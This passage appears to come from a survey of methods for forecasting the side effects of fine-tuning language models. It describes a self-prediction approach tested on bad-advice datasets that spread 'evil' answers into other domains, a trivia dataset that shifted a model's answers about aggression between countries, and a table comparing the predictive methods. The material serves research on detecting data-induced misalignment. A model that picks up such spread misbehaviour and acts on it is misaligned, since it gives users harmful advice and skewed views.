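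They used datasets of bad advice in 100 areas, such as careers and finance, and set half aside for testing. For the pair of careers and finance, for example, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on bad career advice and recorded its answers to finance questions. They then trained the forecasting model to give those answers after only reading examples of the career advice. The 50 training areas gave 2,500 pairs.

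The researchers scored the forecasts by having a judge rate how evil the predicted and actual answers were, then comparing the ratings. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model, the forecasts beat every simpler method tested, including the untrained model and averages from other fine-tuned copies. The forecasts also did well on areas left out of training. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the method did worse than the averages, largely because it predicted the frequency of bad answers poorly.

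The researchers also tried the method on preferences and trivia with no obvious connection between them. In one example, the training data associated numbers with the former German names of places now in Poland. After real fine-tuning, the model named Poland as the country that suffers most from aggression and gave "German" as the aggressor. Without the extra training, the forecasting model named Ukraine and Russia. With the extra training, it named Belgium and Montenegro, so it had learned that the answers would change but still got the new answers wrong.

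This approach gives its forecast in words, so it could reveal a side effect that nobody had thought to measure. The tests do not yet show that it can, because someone who has seen a few cases of bad advice spreading can guess most of the others. The researchers looked for cases that a person could not predict, but failed to reproduce any in models of up to 14 billion weights. The method also needs dozens of fine-tuned models before it can make a forecast. The test areas were of the same kind as the training areas, so it might do much worse on a new kind of dataset.

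### The methods side by side

The table lists the best result for each method. The results come from different tasks and measures, so they cannot be ranked against each other, except for those of description embeddings, persona vectors, activation gradients and trial runs, which were all tested on the benchmark of Liu and colleagues.

| Method | What it needs | When it can be used | What it predicts | Best result |
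|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between weight gradients | Examples of each task and a joint trial run | After the trial run | Which tasks help each other | Correlation of 0.70 for languages, in GradSim |
| First training step | The original model, the data, and good and bad answers to other prompts | Before training | Which groups of prompts will change most | Correlation of 0.80, in Nadaf's experiment |
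| Influence on single examples | A gradient for every example and samples of the behaviour | Before training, if the original model's gradients are informative | Which examples to remove | Attack success cut from 47.7% to 37.0%, by Reddy and colleagues |
| Sparse autoencoder features | The original model, a trained autoencoder and worked examples | Before training | Which subjects will change most in accuracy | Correlation above 0.75, in SAE as a Crystal Ball |
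| Persona vectors or activation gradients | The original model and contrasting responses for each value | Before training | Which pairs of values will show most transfer | Correlation of 0.45 |
| Projection of a dataset onto value vectors | The original model and a sample of the data | Before training | Which values will rise or fall relative to others | Correlation of 0.741, mostly through refusal |
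| Description embeddings | A definition of each value | Before training | Which pairs of values will show most transfer | Correlation of 0.05 |
| Trial run on another model | The planned data and method, and a second model | Before the main run | The effect on each value tested | Correlation of 0.94 |
| Probit line | Calibration runs and the rate in the training domain | After training, or before it with a target rate | The rate of a behaviour in another domain | Median R² of 0.94 on held-out models, for sycophancy |
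| Self-prediction | Dozens of fine-tuned models | Before a new run | Answers to particular questions | Lower error than simpler methods, for bad advice |

For a single planned run, a trial on a smaller model is probably the best predictor. It measures behaviour directly, can detect one-way transfer and uses the same training method as the planned run. Trials become impractical when a developer wants to choose among many possible runs. There are almost 14 million ways to pick six values from 49, too many to train a model on each. Computing 49 persona vectors takes no training, and those vectors give a coherence score for every set. A developer could use the scores to draw up a shortlist and run trials only on the sets in it. A correlation of 0.43 or 0.45 may be enough for this, provided the trials test for side effects the vectors failed to predict.
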